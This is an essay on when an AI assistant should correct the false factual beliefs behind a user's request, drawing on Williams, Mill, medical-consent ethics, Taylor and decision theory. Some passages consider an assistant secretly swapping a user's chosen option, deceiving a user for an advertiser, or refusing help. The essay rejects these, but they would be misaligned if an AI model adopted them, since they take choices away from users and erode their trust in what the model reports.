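# When an AI assistant should correct the factual beliefs behind a user's choices

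## Williams's gin and petrol example, and what it asks of an AI assistant

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to help with a plan they have already chosen for reaching a goal. Sometimes the plan depends on a factual mistake, and the assistant may be unable to serve both the plan and the goal. Its designers have to decide when it should correct the mistake and when it should simply help.

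The best-known philosophical example of this kind comes from *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), an essay by the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams, reprinted in his collection *Moral Luck* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. The man's end, meaning what he wants for its own sake in this choice, is a gin and tonic, and drinking this stuff is his means. He is wrong about the means, because he falsely believes that this action will bring about that end.

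### Reasons and motives

Williams uses the man to examine what it is to have a reason. The sentence "A has a reason to φ", where φ is any action verb, can be read in two ways. On the internal reading, it is true only if, roughly, A has some motive that φ-ing would serve. On the external reading, it can be true even if A has no such motive. Williams defends internal reasons and doubts that anyone can make good sense of external ones.

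These motives make up what Williams calls the agent's subjective motivational set, or S. S includes desires, loyalties, habits of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction and long-term projects, none of which need be selfish. S can change, since a person who thinks harder about what an outcome would be like may lose the desire for it or acquire a new one. According to Williams's proposition (i), an internal reason statement about an agent A is false if A's S lacks the appropriate element.

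The simplest theory would add that every desire in S gives its owner a reason to do whatever would satisfy it. The petrol example is a problem for this theory, because it would be very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Yet if he drinks it, his desire for gin and his belief that this is gin explain his action in the same way that reasons explain any other action. One could therefore stipulate that he has a reason to drink it.

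Williams declines to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol he believes is gin. Saying so would make internal reasons a matter of explaining behaviour only, and would lead people to look elsewhere for reasons that bear on whether an action is rational. Williams thinks that what an observer can truly say about a man's reasons should match what the man could find out by deliberating. His proposition (ii) therefore holds that a desire D in A's motivational set gives A no reason to φ if D exists only because of a false belief, or if A is wrong to think that φ-ing would help to satisfy D.

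The petrol example illustrates both halves, depending on which desire we consider. The man's desire to drink what is in this bottle depends on his false belief that it holds gin, and would vanish if he learned that it holds petrol. He would still want gin, because the false belief only connected that desire to this bottle. He is misinformed, but his reasoning is sound, and Williams adds that he would be acting rationally relative to his false belief if he drank.

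On Williams's theory, he also has a reason to leave the glass alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that he has no present motive to avoid the drink but would acquire one on realising what it was, so a "sound deliberative route" leads from what he already cares about to that motive. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, explains that deliberation is sound in this sense when it is valid, fully imaginative and starts from beliefs cleared of errors. An internal reason, then, is one that a person could reach from their own motives by such deliberation. Because this account requires people to deliberate from true beliefs, it is useful to anyone who wants to defend correction in the name of the user's own ends.

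Some philosophers think Williams went too far in saying that the man has no reason to drink. Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, calls him Bernie and points out that we would expect Bernie to take a sip, would find it strange if he did not, and would say afterwards that he did it for a reason. Schroeder concludes that the word "reason" covers two relations, which Williams did not distinguish. Bernie has a subjective reason to sip, which depends on what he believes, but no objective reason, which depends on the facts.

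Despite their dispute, Williams and Schroeder agree about what an adviser should tell Bernie. By Schroeder's test, a consideration is an objective reason if a fully informed and beneficent bystander would count it when listing the pros and cons of the action. The bystander would list the petrol as a con, but wouldn't list Bernie's belief that he is holding a gin and tonic as a pro, because the mistake doesn't make taking a sip a better idea. Schroeder's idea of a subjective reason adds an explanation of why the bystander would be wrong to call Bernie a fool.

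### Reasons a person does not know about

According to proposition (iii), people can believe they have an internal reason when they have none, as the man with the petrol does, and can have one without knowing it. In Schroeder's example, Ronnie likes dancing but has not heard that there will be dancing at tonight's party. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, and the informed bystander would mention it.

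An assistant with wide knowledge could find facts of this kind behind almost any request, but Williams sets a limit. The unknown fact must have a "fairly close and immediate" relevance to what the person does. Otherwise we say only that he would have a reason if he knew. Williams does not say exactly where the limit falls, but suggests that it has to do with whether the person's ignorance helps to explain what he does. As a rule of thumb, then, a fact is close enough for an assistant to raise if the user would not have made the request knowing it. The case for volunteering the fact is much weaker if it would merely have interested the user or opened up some quite different plan.

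People can also miss their own reasons because they don't know about an element in their S, such as a desire they haven't recognised. An outsider should be slower to speak in these cases, because it is hard to test a claim that a user secretly wants something else, whereas anyone can check whether a bottle holds petrol. Williams also holds that an unrecognised desire gives someone a reason to act only if the action could be a sensible answer to a question that arises partly from that desire.

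### Where factual error stops

A person can act against what looks like their own good without having made a mistake. Williams considers someone who needs medicine but "consistently and persuasively denies any interest in preserving his health". Others may still say that he has a reason to take it. Often they mean this in the internal sense, because they think that at some level he must want to be well. If they stop thinking so but still say he has a reason, they now mean it in the external sense, and their claim is no longer about anything in his motivational set.

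Three imaginary patients show the difference between correcting a belief and urging a different end. The first refuses a drug in the false belief that it does not work. As in the petrol case, a correction serves an end the patient already has. The second has lost interest in health, but only because of a mistaken belief that death is a few weeks away. The apparent difference in ends comes from a factual error. Proposition (ii) covers this case because it applies to desires that depend on false beliefs, and Williams extends it to a lack of interest with the same source. The third patient has every fact right, has thought the matter through, and does not care about health. There is no factual error left to correct, so anyone who keeps pressing is urging a different end.

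Williams warns that we seldom know we have met the last patient, because we would have to know that no false belief is at work and that no deliberation from the person's existing motives would lead to an interest in health. An assistant that has exchanged a few messages with a user knows even less. This is a reason to offer the fact once, since the user's apparent indifference may rest on an error, and a reason not to assume that it must.

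The opposite mistake is to present a demand as information. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James, whose family insists that he join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. He isn't mistaken about his ancestors, and his relatives can't give him any fact that would connect the army with something he wants.

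Finlay recounts that many critics of Williams's wider thesis accuse him of assuming without argument that being rational consists in reasoning well from whatever motives one has. If rationality required a concern for one's health, the patient who does not care about their health would have a reason to take the medicine after all. The objection does not affect the petrol case, because on any theory the man wants gin, not petrol. It matters when a user is indifferent to something like their health, because an assistant guided by the critics' view would then have grounds to dispute the user's ends as well as their factual beliefs. Williams also allows deliberation that settles what an end consists in, such as what would make for an entertaining evening, and in those cases it is harder to say whether the user's ends or factual beliefs are in dispute.

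### What an assistant can do

Suppose that a user is flying to Melbourne in June, believes that it will be summer there, and asks an assistant for a packing list of beach clothes. Her end is to be comfortable on the trip. June is winter in Melbourne. The assistant has at least five possible responses:

- It can help silently, and write the list of beach clothes. This is deference: helping on the basis of the user's belief without disputing it.
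- It can help and correct, by writing the list and adding that June is a winter month there.
- It can correct before helping, by pointing out the season first and waiting to hear whether she still wants the list.
- It can ask a question, for instance what she plans to do in Melbourne. She may know the season perfectly well and be going to a heated pool.
- It can decline to write the list.

Correction here means telling the user that a belief is false or poorly supported, and why, while leaving the choice to her. The assistant can do this before or after helping. The timing matters a good deal when someone is about to drink from a glass, but hardly at all when she is going to pack a suitcase next week. Declining to help changes no belief unless the assistant also explains why, and a user who is simply refused can take the same mistaken plan elsewhere.

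The choice among these responses depends partly on what the user is asking for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. This distinction closely parallels Williams's two ways of describing the man's desire. The beach list is what the user immediately wants, like the contents of the bottle, and comfort in Melbourne is the final goal, like gin. The document tells Claude to attend to both, to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

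Researchers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, have mostly posed the problem without solving it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks what an agent should do if the person instructing it lacks important information or reasons badly. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) considers someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects health, and ends by asking whether an AI system should serve what this person wants or what they would want with accurate beliefs. The question leaves out a third option, which is to tell the smoker about the health effects and see what they want then.

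### Neutrality between ends

Most people who design AI assistants for the public want them to serve users with very different ways of life. A neutral assistant helps users without favouring one view of how to live over another. The idea of neutrality comes from political philosophy, where it applies to the state. A neutral state does not take sides between what John Rawls called comprehensive doctrines, which are people's overall views of life, right and wrong, or good and bad. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) extends the principle to private bodies such as AI developers, but argues that they can only approximate it.

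OpenAI gives its reasons for wanting something of this kind in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on its published rules for how its models should behave. It writes that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers that models follow a ranked set of instructions from the company, developers and users.

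An assistant that is neutral in this way between people's ends should not argue a drinker out of wanting gin. This neutrality doesn't determine whether the assistant should correct the man's belief that the petrol in his bottle is gin, because neither correcting that belief nor deferring to it ranks gin above or below anything else a person might want. Someone may reply that respecting people means taking them as they are, including their mistaken beliefs. That argument for deference needs a premise about beliefs that doesn't follow from neutrality between ends.

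In standard decision theory, a choice depends on how much the chooser values each outcome (utility) and how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is (probability). An assistant can therefore share all of a user's preferences and still favour the opposite choice because its beliefs differ. Suppose the man values a drink of gin at 1, a drink of petrol at −50, and no drink at 0. He is 99 per cent sure that the bottle holds gin, so for him drinking has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = 0.49, and he drinks. An assistant that accepts all his valuations but is 99 per cent sure that the bottle holds petrol gets 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−50) = −49.49, so it would choose not to drink.

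*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this point about assistance games, formal models in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to infer. If the machine forms its own beliefs about the world and learns only the person's tastes, it may choose differently from the person even when their tastes match. A machine that overlooked the man's mistake could also see him raise the glass and wrongly infer that he likes petrol.

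### Correcting a belief and overriding a choice

When an assistant's information contradicts the user's, it can change what the user believes or what the user gets. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a very powerful AI system should aim at, illustrates the difference. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could correct Fred and still leave him to choose, either by advising him to ask for box B or by opening both boxes and letting him look. The helper could instead override his choice by handing him box B or destroying box A with a flamethrower. Quietly moving the diamond into box A would give Fred what he wants but leave him with a false belief about how he got it. The helper could also let Fred choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time.

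Handing over box B is risky even if Fred would thank the helper for it, because the helper may be wrong about where the diamond is or what Fred wants. Advice could be wrong in the same ways, but it gives Fred a chance to catch the error. He may know something about box A that the helper doesn't, or want the box itself. Similarly, an assistant that silently swapped the Melbourne traveller's swimsuits for coats would have spoiled her trip to the heated pool. A remark about the season would have taken her only a few seconds to read.

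A user may hear the facts and still keep to the plan. Anthropic's document covers a small case of this, in which a user wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes and attempt the fix. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that, between people, if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. But he thinks that a genie that explained why a wish was dangerous, then granted it anyway on Fred's indignant orders, would not have helped him.

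Yudkowsky had a hypothetical superintelligence in mind. An assistant that only supplies information is much more like the friend than the genie, because the user still has to act. The genie becomes a closer comparison when the assistant places the order or sends the payment itself. If the user rejects its correction, that assistant must either carry out a plan it expects to fail or refuse.

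## The case for correcting: true beliefs serve the user's own ends

If a man wants gin and mistakes a bottle of petrol for it, an assistant that corrects him helps him get what he wants. Defenders of correction think most factual mistakes about how to reach a goal are like this one. They argue that a user who makes such a mistake already has a reason to welcome the truth, so an assistant can supply it without holding any opinion about how the user should live.

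### Why facts are different from morals

Williams's account of reasons has people deliberate from true beliefs, which invites the objection that a theorist who may correct people's facts may also correct their indifference to their health or to other people. Williams replies in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995), quoted in Sobel's *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (2001), that any rational deliberator has in S, their set of motivations, "a general interest in being factually and rationally correctly informed". Correcting their facts therefore serves a motive they already have. They may or may not also have a concern for morality, and a theorist who builds that concern into the idea of a rational deliberator has to argue for it, since Williams says such a theorist "cannot get that conclusion for nothing".

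Williams treats prudence the same way. The encyclopedia entry *Internal and external reasons* contrasts him with Henry Sidgwick, who thought reason requires people to value all times of their lives equally. For Williams, people have reason to give the distant future as much weight as the near future only if they happen to have a prudential psychology. Suppose a thirty-year-old asks an assistant to help her plan a trip that will use up her savings. If she wrongly believes the state pension will match her salary, Williams's principles allow the assistant to correct her. But the assistant has nothing to correct on his view if she knows what the pension pays and cares little about being seventy.

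Phan (2008), in *Are There Internal Reasons?*, recounts that Williams compared the attitude behind his theory to that of "an imaginative and informed advisor" who takes seriously the words "If I were you". Those words could refer to what the person would want for themselves if they were fully informed, but this reading would lead to bad advice. Sobel gives the example of a person who can't tell an expensive, complex wine from a cheap one. If they knew everything about wine, they might well have a refined palate and want the expensive bottle, but as they are, they couldn't appreciate it. Sobel therefore follows the philosopher Peter Railton in asking what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual, less informed person to want or do. This reading also explains why ignorant people have reason to learn things, even though their fully informed selves would have no use for more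 information. An assistant that follows it will tell the buyer that the two wines differ in price but probably won't taste different to them.

Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, gives a reason for caution about deriving rules for advisers from Williams's theory. On his reading, Williams was describing what makes statements about reasons true, not offering a criterion for people to use in deliberation. People deciding what to do mostly look at the world rather than at their own motives, so an adviser can say "that's petrol" without mentioning anybody's desire for gin. The theory therefore can't by itself oblige an assistant to say anything, so the case for correcting needs the further premise that the assistant's job is to serve the user's ends. Most developers accept this premise, at least within limits, and so do most users when they ask for help.

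### Mill's unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill reached a similar view of factual mistakes through his theory of liberty. In *On Liberty* (1859), he imagines a person starting to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". Mill reasons that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the person does not desire to fall into the river.

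Mill limits this permission to cases where the harm is certain. When there is only a danger, Mill thinks nobody but the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so bystanders should warn him and then let him go. He makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think. An assistant that only converses nearly always has time to give a warning, and it usually knows only that a plan is risky, so Mill's example gives it a strong reason to speak and almost none to do more.

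The example also shows why a warning can make a choice more worthy of respect. Mill wants people left alone partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds what they chose desirable, or at least endurable. The traveller's first step onto the bridge is poor evidence that he finds the river endurable, because he doesn't know he is risking a fall into it. If he walks on after hearing the warning, we learn that he wants to cross enough to take that risk.

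Mill applies the same thinking to the sale of poisons. He thinks the law may require a label on the bottle, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous, but not a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make the poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate uses. A sentence of correction from an assistant is like the label, whereas refusing to help until the user proves that they understand the risks is closer to requiring the certificate.

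### Savulescu and Momeyer on informed consent

Medicine has a long practice of telling people facts for the sake of their own choices. Doctors must give patients relevant information before treating them, and the usual justification is respect for autonomy, meaning a person's ability to run their own life. The bioethicists Savulescu and Momeyer, in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?* (1997), argue that this justification commits doctors to more than handing over information. Their argument has four steps:

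1. Holding true beliefs promotes autonomy.
2. Information matters because it helps people to hold the relevant true beliefs.
3. Information is not enough for this, because people must also think rationally about it.
4. So if doctors should inform their patients, they should also help them to reason better.

Savulescu and Momeyer argue that false beliefs reduce a person's autonomy, because people can't work out what they want until they know what each option would involve. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, rejects this and holds that false beliefs leave autonomy intact. HumanAgencyBench, a set of tests for AI assistants, is partly in line with Savulescu and Momeyer's view, since it counts correcting misinformation as support for human agency.

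The third step is easiest to see in a case that Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, takes from the philosopher Rebecca Walker. Maureen has HIV and refuses medication that would greatly improve her chances of survival. She accepts the statistics, but reasons that they have nothing to do with her because either she will die within ten years or she won't. Instead of repeating the survival rates, an assistant would do better to point out that, although one of the two outcomes must happen, the medication affects which one.

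Savulescu and Momeyer hold that an autonomous choice should rest on rational beliefs but need not itself be rational, so they don't ask doctors to make patients choose sensibly. Their example is Jim, who smokes despite knowing all the good and bad effects. They assume that the harms outweigh the benefits, which gives Jim good reason to stop, but they still count his choice as autonomous. Pugh agrees only if Jim himself values the pleasure of smoking above a longer life. If Jim thinks he ought to stop but smokes anyway, Pugh doubts that the choice is autonomous. In either case, an assistant that had accurately told Jim the health risks would have no factual error left to correct.

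Nobody has true beliefs about everything that bears on a choice, so the argument also needs a way to identify the beliefs that matter. Pugh calls a true belief "decisionally necessary" if a person must hold it to connect their values with their options. A man who agrees to a vasectomy without knowing that it will make him infertile lacks such a belief, and Pugh doubts that he is consenting to a vasectomy at all. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* (2025) adds that he doesn't need to know the biomechanics of sperm production. An assistant could use the same distinction to avoid overwhelming users with minor corrections.

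According to Pugh, a false belief undermines autonomy if there is no nearby possible world, roughly no way that things could easily have gone, in which the person acts on the same belief and succeeds. For example, Sheila is thirsty and fills a glass from her kitchen tap, reasonably believing that the water will quench her thirst, but the water is contaminated. Like Williams's man, she reasons well but does something that cannot get her what she wants, so by Pugh's test her belief undermines her autonomy. By contrast, a patient who wrongly expects to escape a side effect that strikes fewer than one patient in a hundred still consents autonomously, because things could easily have turned out as expected.

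The test's result depends on which facts one holds fixed. Pugh considers a patient whose unusual body makes the rare side effect certain, and replies that there are nearby worlds in which the patient's body is normal. One could equally say that there is a nearby world in which Sheila's tap water is clean. An assistant will find it easier to estimate how likely the user's plan is to work, and how much the user could lose, than to apply this test.

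### Jehovah's Witnesses

Savulescu and Momeyer apply their argument to Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse life-saving blood transfusions. These patients often understand that they may die, but refuse because they believe that the Bible forbids taking in blood and that eternal life depends on obeying it. Savulescu and Momeyer think that doctors ought to inform such patients of the consequences of refusal and also help them reason about those consequences. According to Bock (2012), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, they call the patients' belief unresponsive to evidence because it rests on literal readings that ignore the history of the biblical texts. They also call it inconsistent, because Christians drink wine as the blood of Jesus at communion and because St Paul taught believers to live by faith and not as slaves to the law.

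Bock answers both charges. Witnesses regard the wine as a symbol, so drinking it is not consuming blood. Paul did not reject all rules, and according to the Book of Acts he himself delivered the instruction to abstain from blood. Bock also suspects that only a message from God or from the afterlife could show a Witness that the teaching is wrong.

These replies point to a limit on the argument. The Witness's belief has the form of a belief about means, because it connects refusing blood with eternal life. But a doctor can't check it as anyone could check a bottle for petrol, and a doctor who disputes it is arguing about religion. A Witness might also make mistakes that can be checked. Bock quotes a long-standing Witness policy under which each member decides whether to accept albumin, a protein from blood plasma. A Witness who refused albumin in the belief that the religion forbids it to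 everyone would be wrong, and telling them so would serve their wish to be a faithful Witness. The physician Muramoto would go further and have doctors raise questions, without coercion, about misinformation and irrationality behind the blood doctrine itself.

Bock worries more about making rational belief a condition of valid consent. Competent adults often make irrational medical decisions, and he doubts that anyone could define rationality without imposing the beliefs of the dominant culture. This is a good reason not to let doctors overrule patients whose beliefs they think irrational, but a much weaker reason against talking to those patients. English law distinguishes between the two. Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a seriously ill patient, did not believe her doctors when they told her that she was dying. Practical Ethics' *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024)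 reports that the Court of Appeal accepted that she was mistaken about her condition but held that this was no ground for finding that she lacked the capacity to decide. *Wish to die trying to live* (2025) argues that she appeared to understand what her doctors told her and was able to believe it, unlike a patient with severe delusions. Her doctors were right to tell her what they believed was true, even though she was entitled to reject it.

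### When a correction pays by the user's own values

Suppose a user is choosing between two ways, A and B, of reaching an end. The user thinks A has a 90 per cent chance of success and B a 60 per cent chance. The assistant agrees about B but gives A only a 10 per cent chance. Success is worth 100 to the user and failure nothing. The table gives the expected value of each option, which is its chance of success multiplied by 100.

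| | Value of A | Value of B | Effect of moving from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the user is right | 90 | 60 | loses 30 |
| If the assistant is right | 10 | 60 | gains 50 |

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant is right, and assume for now that either the assistant or the user is exactly right. Moving from A to B then changes the user's expected value by 50*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 80*p* − 30, which is positive when *p* is above 0.375. Moving can serve the user's own values even if the assistant is more likely to be wrong than right, because acting on the user's mistake would lose more value than acting on the assistant's. In general, if switching gains G when the assistant is right and loses L when the user is right, the threshold for *p* is L/(L + G).

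The value of success doesn't affect the threshold, since doubling it doubles both the gain and the loss, but the size of the disagreement affects it a great deal. If the assistant had given A a 50 per cent chance, switching to B would gain only 10 if the assistant were right, and the threshold would rise to 30/40, or 0.75. An assistant that follows this rule will speak up readily when it thinks a plan is nearly hopeless, but will need to be fairly sure of itself before it objects to a plan that is only slightly worse than another.

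The calculation so far applies only if the user switches to B when corrected, but the user may weigh the correction and keep to A. A user who gives the assistant only a 20 per cent chance of being right should keep to A, because by the same arithmetic switching would lose 14 on average. If the user switches with probability *r* when the assistant is right and *s* when it is wrong, the expected gain from speaking is 50*pr* − 30(1 − *p*)*s*.

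If users can tell good corrections from bad ones, *r* is higher than *s* and the assistant can correct them on weaker evidence. With *r* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.4, the threshold falls to about 0.23. If confident mistakes persuade people better than careful truths do, so that *r* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 0.55. This is a strong practical argument for explaining corrections, since users who know only that the assistant disagrees have little basis for judging whether it is right.

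This reasoning depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. An assistant that is right in 30 per cent of disputes like this one but puts *p* at 90 per cent will keep offering corrections that leave users who follow them worse off by 6 on average. The estimate should also account for the user's disagreement. Someone who has used method A for years may know something about it that isn't in the conversation, and the truth may lie between the two forecasts.

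The model leaves out other things that users care about. Corrections take time to read, and frequent ones are tiresome. A user may also value A for its own sake, like a gardener who would rather grow tomatoes from seed than buy plants that are more likely to fruit. Most seriously, the same calculation would favour secretly giving the user B, because it doesn't distinguish telling people the odds from deceiving them. The case for correction over manipulation therefore needs another basis, such as Savulescu and Momeyer's concern with autonomy.

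### Does this smuggle in an outside standard?

Williams's argument was supposed to rely only on the person's own motives. Critics object that requiring true beliefs imposes an outside standard. Sobel makes this objection in two parts. First, Williams demands an argument from anyone who claims that all rational people are committed to morality, but gives none for his own claim that they all have an interest in correct information. One possible reply is that belief by its nature aims at truth, so anyone who has beliefs must want true ones. Sobel thinks this reply might succeed, but points out that Williams would hardly accept such a sketchy argument from a moralist.

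Second, if everyone wanted to be informed, they would all have a reason to become informed, but this wouldn't prove, as Williams needs it to, that having the facts is part of what makes deliberation sound. Similarly, if everyone wanted to see great works of art, it wouldn't follow that sound deliberation must happen in front of them.

In a related argument, Phan uses the petrol case to ask why the desires a person would have if informed give them reasons, when the desires they have because they are misinformed do not. Phan argues that a defender of Williams must either leave this unexplained or admit that at least one reason, the reason to pursue what one would want if informed, does not come from the person's motives.

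One reply comes from the philosopher Connie Rosati. Sobel considers her theory of a person's good more promising than Williams's argument. Rosati asks what people would care about in certain improved conditions, such as being better informed, but adds that the conditions count only if the person would accept their authority. The person need only accept it when thinking about what to care about in the best conditions that people can normally attain. They would then endorse the standard of true belief themselves. An assistant can roughly apply this test by asking whether the user would be glad, on calm reflection, to have had the fact before choosing.

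Sobel agrees with Williams that sound deliberation requires correct facts but not prudence or morality, but would defend this without relying on each person having an interest in truth. Sobel believes such a defence exists but does not give it, so the theory depends partly on a missing argument.

An assistant doesn't need the full theory to justify a correction. Sobel allows that if people have an interest in correct information, this may help to show that they have a reason to become informed, and that is enough. Not everyone has to share the interest. The traveller packing for Melbourne has an interest in knowing the season because she wants a comfortable trip, whether or not she cares about truth in general. The smuggled-norm objection damages Williams's claim about all rational agents. It would also be a serious problem for an assistant that corrected every false belief on the ground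 that everyone wants the truth, but it does little harm to the case for correcting a belief that bears on what the user is trying to do.

### People who would rather not know

Mill thought that nobody could wish not to know that a bottle contains poison, and he was very nearly right. But people sometimes prefer not to know other facts. A woman whose father died of an inherited disease may decline to find out whether she carries the gene, and a man who has spent ten years on a novel may not want to hear how few manuscripts get published.

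Defenders of correction can accept many of these refusals on their own principles. The novelist may care more about keeping up his spirits than about having correct information. If he asks for help with chapter twelve, the odds of publication aren't relevant to anything he is deciding. In terms of the earlier calculation, he has no option B to switch to, so telling him the odds does some harm and has no expected benefit.

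But if he asks for help drafting a resignation letter because he expects the publisher's advance to pay his mortgage, his wish not to know conflicts with his wish to keep his house. An assistant can partly respect his wish not to know by saying only that the plan depends on money that may not come, and asking whether he wants the figures.

How far it should press him is a separate matter. *Premature consent and patient duties* discusses the philosopher Davis's distinction between having been informed of a fact and being informed of it. Patients have been informed once a doctor has disclosed the fact and they understand it, but they are informed only if they also believe it. A doctor's duty to disclose ordinarily ends when the patient understands. For a few especially important facts, such as the risks of a clinical trial, doctors must try to "disabuse an individual of even a resolutely held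 false belief". By this standard, an assistant has usually done enough once it has told the novelist plainly about the advance, but it should try harder with a man who laughs off the news about the petrol.

A refusal to know can also rest on a factual mistake. The woman with the family disease may have declined the test because she believes nothing can be done, when a treatment has become available. An assistant can tell her about the treatment without telling her anything about her genes, and she can then decide again whether she wants to know.

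## The case for deferring: a choice made on a false belief is still one's own

Savulescu and Momeyer want doctors to correct patients partly because they think false beliefs make people less autonomous. Someone who favours deference can reply that people run their own lives by making up their own minds, even when they have the facts wrong. On this view, the traveller who packs swimsuits for a Melbourne winter has made her own choice. An assistant that comments uninvited involves itself in her decision and may imply that she can't manage her own affairs. She can ask if she wants a second opinion. The designers of a widely used assistant have a further reason for restraint, because a bad habit of correction will recur in millions of conversations.

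### Taylor on error and autonomy

James Stacey Taylor, a philosopher at the College of New Jersey, argues in *Social Philosophy and Policy* (Winter 2024 issue, published online February 2025) that error and ignorance do not in themselves make people less autonomous. In his broad sense, people are autonomous with respect to a decision if they direct themselves in making it. He calls his position the Revisionary View and contrasts it with what he calls the Standard View, which holds that people are less autonomous when they act on a false belief or in ignorance of something they would have thought relevant.

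Taylor first presents the case for the Standard View, using an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis. Stalin once owned them, and Courtney is unwilling to store anything that belonged to a dictator. In one version, Candace knows all this and keeps quiet about the skis' history. In the other, neither woman knows the history. It seems clear that Courtney doesn't choose autonomously when Candace tricks her. But Courtney's state of mind is the same in both versions, so her ignorance seems to undermine her autonomy even when nobody tricks her. Taylor calls the skis' history a deal-breaker, meaning a fact that would have changed the decision.

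He also cites an argument by Sarah Buss that applies well to Williams's man. The man authorises himself to drink what is in the glass because he thinks drinking it is a way of drinking gin. In an obvious sense, then, the man has not authorised himself to drink petrol.

To support the Revisionary View, Taylor cites the Canadian Health Coalition, which opposes paying people who give blood plasma. Some of its members believe that payment would make Canada less self-sufficient in blood products, threaten free access to them and make them less safe. Taylor holds that all three beliefs are false. Yet the members choose their goals, work out a plan, lobby the government and raise money, and they seem fully in charge of what they do. Religious patients are another example. Jehovah's Witnesses and Catholics disagree about whether the Bible forbids blood transfusions, so at least one group is wrong,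 but we don't conclude that its members' decisions aren't their own.

Taylor tries to settle the matter with the example of Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knew raccoons only from Disney cartoons, and thought they were three to five inches long. When he saw ordinary raccoons in America, he called the police to report monstrous ones. On the Standard View, Seamus was not fully autonomous in making the call, because he was wrong about the normal size of raccoons. Taylor replies that whether Seamus directed himself depends on facts about Seamus, not facts about raccoons.

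His second argument is that the Standard View would make autonomy far too rare. A better option that one doesn't know about can also be a deal-breaker. On that view, someone who buys a brand-name medicine without knowing that their insurance would pay for a chemically identical generic lacks autonomy in buying it. So do many people who have missed a better bargain, diet or partner.

The second argument seems stronger than the first, because some kinds of control depend on the outside world. A driver whose steering wheel has come loose is no longer steering the car, even if nothing in the driver's mind has changed. Taylor could answer that the driver is still directing an attempt to steer, and that this is all autonomy requires. But people who ask an assistant for help usually want their attempts to succeed, which gives the assistant a reason to correct them even if their autonomy is not at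 stake.

According to Taylor, Arnon Keren and Ori Lev hold a position between the two views, that false beliefs compromise autonomy but ignorance does not. An assistant that followed it would correct the traveller's belief about June but would have less reason to volunteer facts she had no beliefs about.

### Why deception is different

If Courtney's ignorance does not harm her autonomy, Taylor has to explain how Candace's trick does. He answers that deceivers take control of what the other person does. He compares three physicians who prescribe a blood-pressure drug that can cause erectile dysfunction. The first knows that the patient would refuse such a drug, and lies so that he will take it. The second believes that the drug has no such effect. The third knows about the effect but is too lazy to mention it, and hands over somebody else's list of side effects, which happens to omit it.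 She doesn't care whether the patient takes the drug, and would tell him the truth if he asked. Only the first physician usurps the patient's autonomy, because only she has decided what he will do and shaped his beliefs to make him do it.

A deferential assistant is in roughly the third physician's position. If it writes the beach list without mentioning the season, it hasn't taken over the traveller's decision, as long as it would tell her the season if she asked. Deference therefore has to include honest answers to direct questions. If the assistant kept quiet so that she would buy swimwear from an advertiser, it would be more like the first physician.

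By the same test, an assistant that corrects the traveller doesn't usurp her autonomy either, since it tells her the truth and leaves her to decide. Taylor removes one reason for correcting people but gives no reason against it. He could accept the claim in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) that misinformed users may be working against their own goals, and still deny that they are any less in charge of what they do.

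### When help depends on consent

Taylor thinks that valid consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. He describes a patient whose religion forbids anyone to break human skin intentionally. She agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking the doctor will only put a tube down her throat, and wakes to find the doctor has cut her open. She directed herself throughout, so she was autonomous, but she never consented to an incision. People consent to something on the condition that it is roughly what they have in mind. Taylor concludes that doctors should inform patients for the sake of consent. He leaves open whether consent matters because it protects well-being or because respect for persons requires it.

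Not knowing about a better alternative doesn't cancel consent in the same way. If you agree to go out with Jill without knowing that Jack, whom you prefer, is available, you have still agreed to go out with Jill.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to book a hotel room that she believes she can cancel for free, and she would never book one she couldn't cancel. If the booking is non-refundable, Taylor's account implies that she hasn't consented to it, even though she gave the instruction. The assistant should tell her before it pays, but it has no similar duty to mention a cheaper room nearby.

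### Whose decision it is

A more direct reason for restraint is that competent people have authority over their own affairs. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) imagines Bob, a stroke patient who needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the operation's small risks and large benefits but thinks it isn't worth the risk. Because he refuses it, his doctor must not operate.

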